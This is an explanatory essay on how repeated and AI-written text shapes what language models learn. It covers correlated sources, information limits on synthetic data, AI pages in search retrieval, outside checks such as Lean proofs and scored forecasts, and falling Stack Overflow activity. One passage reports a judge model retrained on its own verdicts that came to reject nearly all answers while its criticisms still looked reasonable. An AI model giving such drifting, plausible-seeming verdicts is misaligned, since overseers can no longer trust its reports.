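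In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested both situations by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they all followed the same false rule. The test compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%.

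A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% against random errors. It scored about 49% against the consistent false rule, so it chose the true solution no more often than the false one. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model chose it in 72% of comparisons. When the rule supplied 80%, the model chose it in 90% of comparisons.

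Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs did not prefer the originals. The one exception to the pattern was a false rule affecting only the first multiplication in a problem, which the models did not fully adopt, for reasons that remain unclear. These models are far smaller than commercial ones. Still, mathematics is presumably a favourable case for learning what is true, because correct solutions fit together, whereas a fact such as the length of one frog may have no bearing on anything else in a corpus.

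More training does not reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether a model's answers follow what is true or what sounds true. The researchers showed the model claims that were obviously true or false, then tested it on common misconceptions and surprising truths (for example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there). As pretraining went on, the model's answers switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true.

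### Ten reports or one

Agreement counts as evidence only as far as the sources are independent. Suppose the odds that a rare frog lives on a certain hill are 1 to 1,000, and that a hiker's report of seeing it is three times likelier if the frog is there than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one report multiplies the odds by 3. If ten hikers climb the hill separately and all report the frog, the odds are multiplied by

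3¹⁰ = 59,049

and become about 59 to 1 in favour. Now suppose that only one hiker climbed the hill and the other nine copied her post. They would have copied it whether or not she was right, so their posts are equally likely either way and multiply the odds by 1. The ten posts together multiply the odds by 3, which leaves them at 3 to 1,000.

Copies still help establish what the original source said. If the first hiker deletes her post, nine matching copies are good evidence of its wording, but they add no evidence for the frog.

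Most sources fall somewhere between independent observers and pure copyists. For numerical estimates, statisticians measure this with a correlation r between the errors of any two sources. If each of n estimates has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of independent estimates would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The n correlated estimates are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

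effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 pages and a correlation r of 0.1, the effective number of independent pages is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more pages can never raise that number above 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 pages | 1,000 pages | 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
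| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from a thousand pages to a million adds about 0.1 to the effective number. One more person who measures the frog independently adds 1, if the learner gives the new measurement enough weight.

Asking several language models has the same problem. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software and found a correlation of about 0.52, so the five provided as much information as 1.6 independent models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values. By the formula, those 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

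A vote among models can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer.

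### What rewriting cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the limits of copying precise. Processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that learn from model-written text. If X is the part of the world in question, D is the text and Z is the trained model, then

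I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a second model learns only from pages that Z writes, it cannot contain more information about X than Z does. For example, rewording the biologist's measurements of eleven frogs will not supply the length of a twelfth.

The inequality applies only while nothing else enters the process. If training also uses an outside signal S, such as a thermometer reading or the result of a test, the limit rises to

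I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The added term is the information S provides about the world beyond what the text already contains. The verifier in Yi and colleagues' experiment could improve a model trained on its own output because it supplied this kind of information.

Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether chatbot answers met users' requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts, without such a signal. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all. Its criticisms seemed reasonable in every round, so someone reading only one round's verdicts might not have noticed the drift.

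They also count a second model as an outside signal, as long as it stays fixed. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on questions it had written, with answers that a stronger model had checked. The smaller model averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests, compared with 71.9% after training on human-written data. The stronger model's knowledge may explain some of this small gain.

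The inequality also ignores how hard information is to extract. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human by learning from the rules and playing against itself, without studying human games. In the inequality's sense, good strategies were already implicit in the rules, but no player could find them just by reading the rules. Similarly, a theorem is implicit in known axioms, but a mathematician still has to derive it.

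Computation can therefore produce useful knowledge without new observations, especially in mathematics and games. It can do less with facts about the world. A model could calculate the average length of the biologist's eleven frogs, or detect that a travel guide's 42 millimetres contradicts her table, but it could not work out the colour of the eggs if nobody had recorded it.

### Copies in live answers

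Copied claims also reach users through chatbots that search the web. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulated this with 1,000 real search queries that had known answers. The researchers collected ten web pages for each query from Google. A small OpenAI model then wrote 20 more pages per query by combining content from randomly chosen originals, as someone might do to attract search traffic. The researchers added these pages one at a time and had a standard keyword-based program, BM25, choose the ten best for another model to use in its answer.

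| AI share of available pages | AI share of top ten | AI share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |

The AI-written pages were overrepresented in the top results, probably because the model that wrote them had instructions to include suitable search terms. Yet the answers stayed about as accurate as before. When a language model rather than BM25 ranked the pages, accuracy even rose slightly, from 68% to 70%.

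The stable accuracy makes sense, because the new pages combined information from the originals. A judge model found the correct answer in 66.8% of the new pages, compared with 51.7% of the originals. But ten search results that look independent may now rest on the same few pages, so other results are less likely to contradict a mistake in those pages. The test used common questions with known answers, and every AI-written page drew directly on human web pages. It did not cover later pages that draw on the AI-written ones, or questions that only one page in the world answers correctly.

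Yu and colleagues also tested pages in which a model had replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When these made up 67% of the available pages, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten results, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The language model ranker excluded nearly all of them, though their clickbait style may have made them easier to detect.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four search assistants, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then ran Pangram's detector on the 19,154 cited sources whose text they could extract. About 16% were AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

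The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of a test set of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. But 16% is less than the estimated AI-written share of the web, and the audit did not check whether the AI-written sources were wrong. Only 2.9% of the AI-written sources came from the 25 most cited sites, such as Wikipedia and government sites. Most came from sites that the assistants cited only a few times, where a reader has little reputation to judge by. One of the sites cited more often was an AI fact-checking site.

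Once an assistant has several pages in front of it, repetition can affect it again. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting statements about invented people, places and products. When the models saw each statement once, they generally preferred a government agency or newspaper to a private person or social media account. Then the researchers repeated the social media version:

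- If two different accounts each gave the same table of facts, the models' preference moved towards it by an average of 34 percentage points.
- If the same account gave the table twice, the preference moved by 30 points, although there was no second source.
- If the table appeared once with both accounts named above it, the preference moved by only 6 points.

The models responded mainly to the repeated text, and much less to the number of sources behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped only partly. In one small model, extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. But the repeated tables in that experiment were identical. On the web, a program would first have to detect that a thousand differently worded pages about a frog all come from one report.

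### Checks outside the text

An outside check helps only if its result depends on whether the statement is true. Each kind of check works only for some subjects.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions describe anything real |
| Running code | What a program does on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the program does what people need |
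| Experiment or sensor | Measurable conditions at a known place and time | The past, and anything nobody has an instrument for |
| Forecast scored later | Whether a predicted event happened | Questions without a clear outcome or deadline |
| Expert rating | Errors that a specialist can recognise | Facts that the specialist doesn't know either |
| Fresh human report | What somebody saw, heard or experienced | Whether the person remembers and reports it accurately |

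The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how strong a check can be. The conjecture concerned whether quantum computers could answer most yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. In November 2026, an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved that they cannot. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of its run.

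Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, verified the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so nobody had to trust the model or count how many texts agreed with it. People still had to check that the statement given to Lean was the intended conjecture. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

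Code allows a similar check, though usually a weaker one. A program that sorts frog lengths can pass ten tests and then crash on an empty list. But running code can also provide new observations. If a new version of a software library changes what a command does, a model that can run code can discover the change by trying the command, even if nobody has written about it.

Sensors extend this to the physical world. For example, a recorder in the forest could log the frog's calls all night. But readings from the same instrument are not independent. A thousand measurements from one badly calibrated balance all share its error, just as copies of a page can share its misprint.

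Forecasts are checked against later events, so a forecaster cannot copy the answer from existing text. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

AI systems now do well on such tests. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, each group competing as a team, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. This is good evidence that models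 can learn about the world and not just repeat what people have written, at least for questions that a dated event can settle.

Expert ratings cover more subjects but depend on what the experts know. A herpetologist who has never seen the new frog can only judge whether 42 millimetres is plausible for its family. If she asks a chatbot about the frog before rating the chatbot's answer, her rating hardly counts as a separate source.

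Model-written text that passes a good check can be better grounded than human text that nobody has checked. A proof that the proof checker Lean has verified is stronger evidence for a theorem than an unchecked proof by a respected mathematician, and a program's log of thermometer readings is better evidence of last night's temperature than a resident's guess.

History, local news, personal testimony and contested judgments have few checks of this kind. Suppose a town council votes to close a library after a heated meeting. The minutes record the vote, but nobody can rerun the meeting to find out who cried or what a councillor promised a parent in the corridor. Another witness can support or contradict the parent's account of that promise. If the only reporter stayed at home and a model filled in the scene from the agenda, no later computation could recover what happened.

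Historians have some physical checks, such as dating a parchment, but these seldom reveal why somebody wrote on it. Whether the council was right to close the library is a different kind of question, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it, and a majority of raters favoring one side does not make that side correct.

### Who still reports in public?

Models therefore still need people to write down what they find. The best evidence on whether people do comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions. People posted 207,204 questions there in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

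Chatbots did not cause all of the decline. The number of questions asked each year fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and critics had long complained about hostile moderation. But the number fell 92% over the next three years, to 108,981 in 2025. These counts leave out deleted questions, so the earlier totals were probably higher.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. A language model, tested against human ratings, classified a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to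 53.8%. Topics that the site had already covered heavily also lost share to rarer ones.

This is the least harmful way for such a site to shrink. The thousandth question about how to sort a list adds very little, since the first few hundred answers already cover it. But the number of advanced questions can still fall even as their share rises, because the total is much smaller. If Python questions also fell by 80%, perhaps a quarter fewer advanced ones were asked than the trend predicted. Some easy questions are valuable too, because they are often the first public sign that a new release has broken something.

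The people who answer have changed as well. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared users' activity in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted them less often. Some of the new answers were therefore probably model output that people posted as their own, despite the site's ban on it.

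Kim and colleagues note that private conversations with a chatbot leave no searchable archive and get no scrutiny from other users. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its advice failed makes a useful observation, but the company running the chatbot may be the only one to see it.

People still write in public. Earlier research cited by Han and colleagues found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people also go to socialize, and another study found newcomers posting more in its factual forums. Neither result shows how many of those posts contain first-hand observations. Programming may also be easier to keep grounded than other subjects, because a model can run code that nobody has posted about, but it can't attend a council meeting to find out what happened.

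### Copying before chatbots

People copied one another's mistakes long before language models. Newspapers reprint agency stories, and hundreds of websites repeated Dylan Breves's invented name for the coati. Models also learned many of their errors from people, as tests show when models repeat common misconceptions. One could conclude that AI-written text only adds to an old problem, and that readers should judge a page by its evidence, whoever wrote it.

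Much of this is right. The formula for the effective number of sources applies to both people and models, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment the AI-written pages were correct more often than the human-written ones. Accuracy also matters as well as independence, since one accurate source can be more useful than ten independent guesses.

Copying now happens on a larger scale, and more texts come from the same few models. A person with a chatbot can publish more pages in an afternoon than a newsroom could once write in a month. The errors in those pages also tend to be more correlated than the errors in people's judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. A thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 count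 as about 5 independent forecasters, while a thousand models at 0.77 would count as about 1.3.

Forecasts are only a rough guide to web pages, because two pages by the same model may draw on different documents and nobody has measured the correlation for the web as a whole. The difference is still large enough to matter, because shared errors of this kind are harder to trace than copied ones. If a widely used model has wrongly learned that the frog is 42 millimetres long, a thousand site owners who have never read one another's pages can all publish that mistake in different words.

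Some errors are also easier to fix because they have so few origins. When a developer corrects the figure in one model, that improves every page people later write with it, although the thousand old pages stay online.
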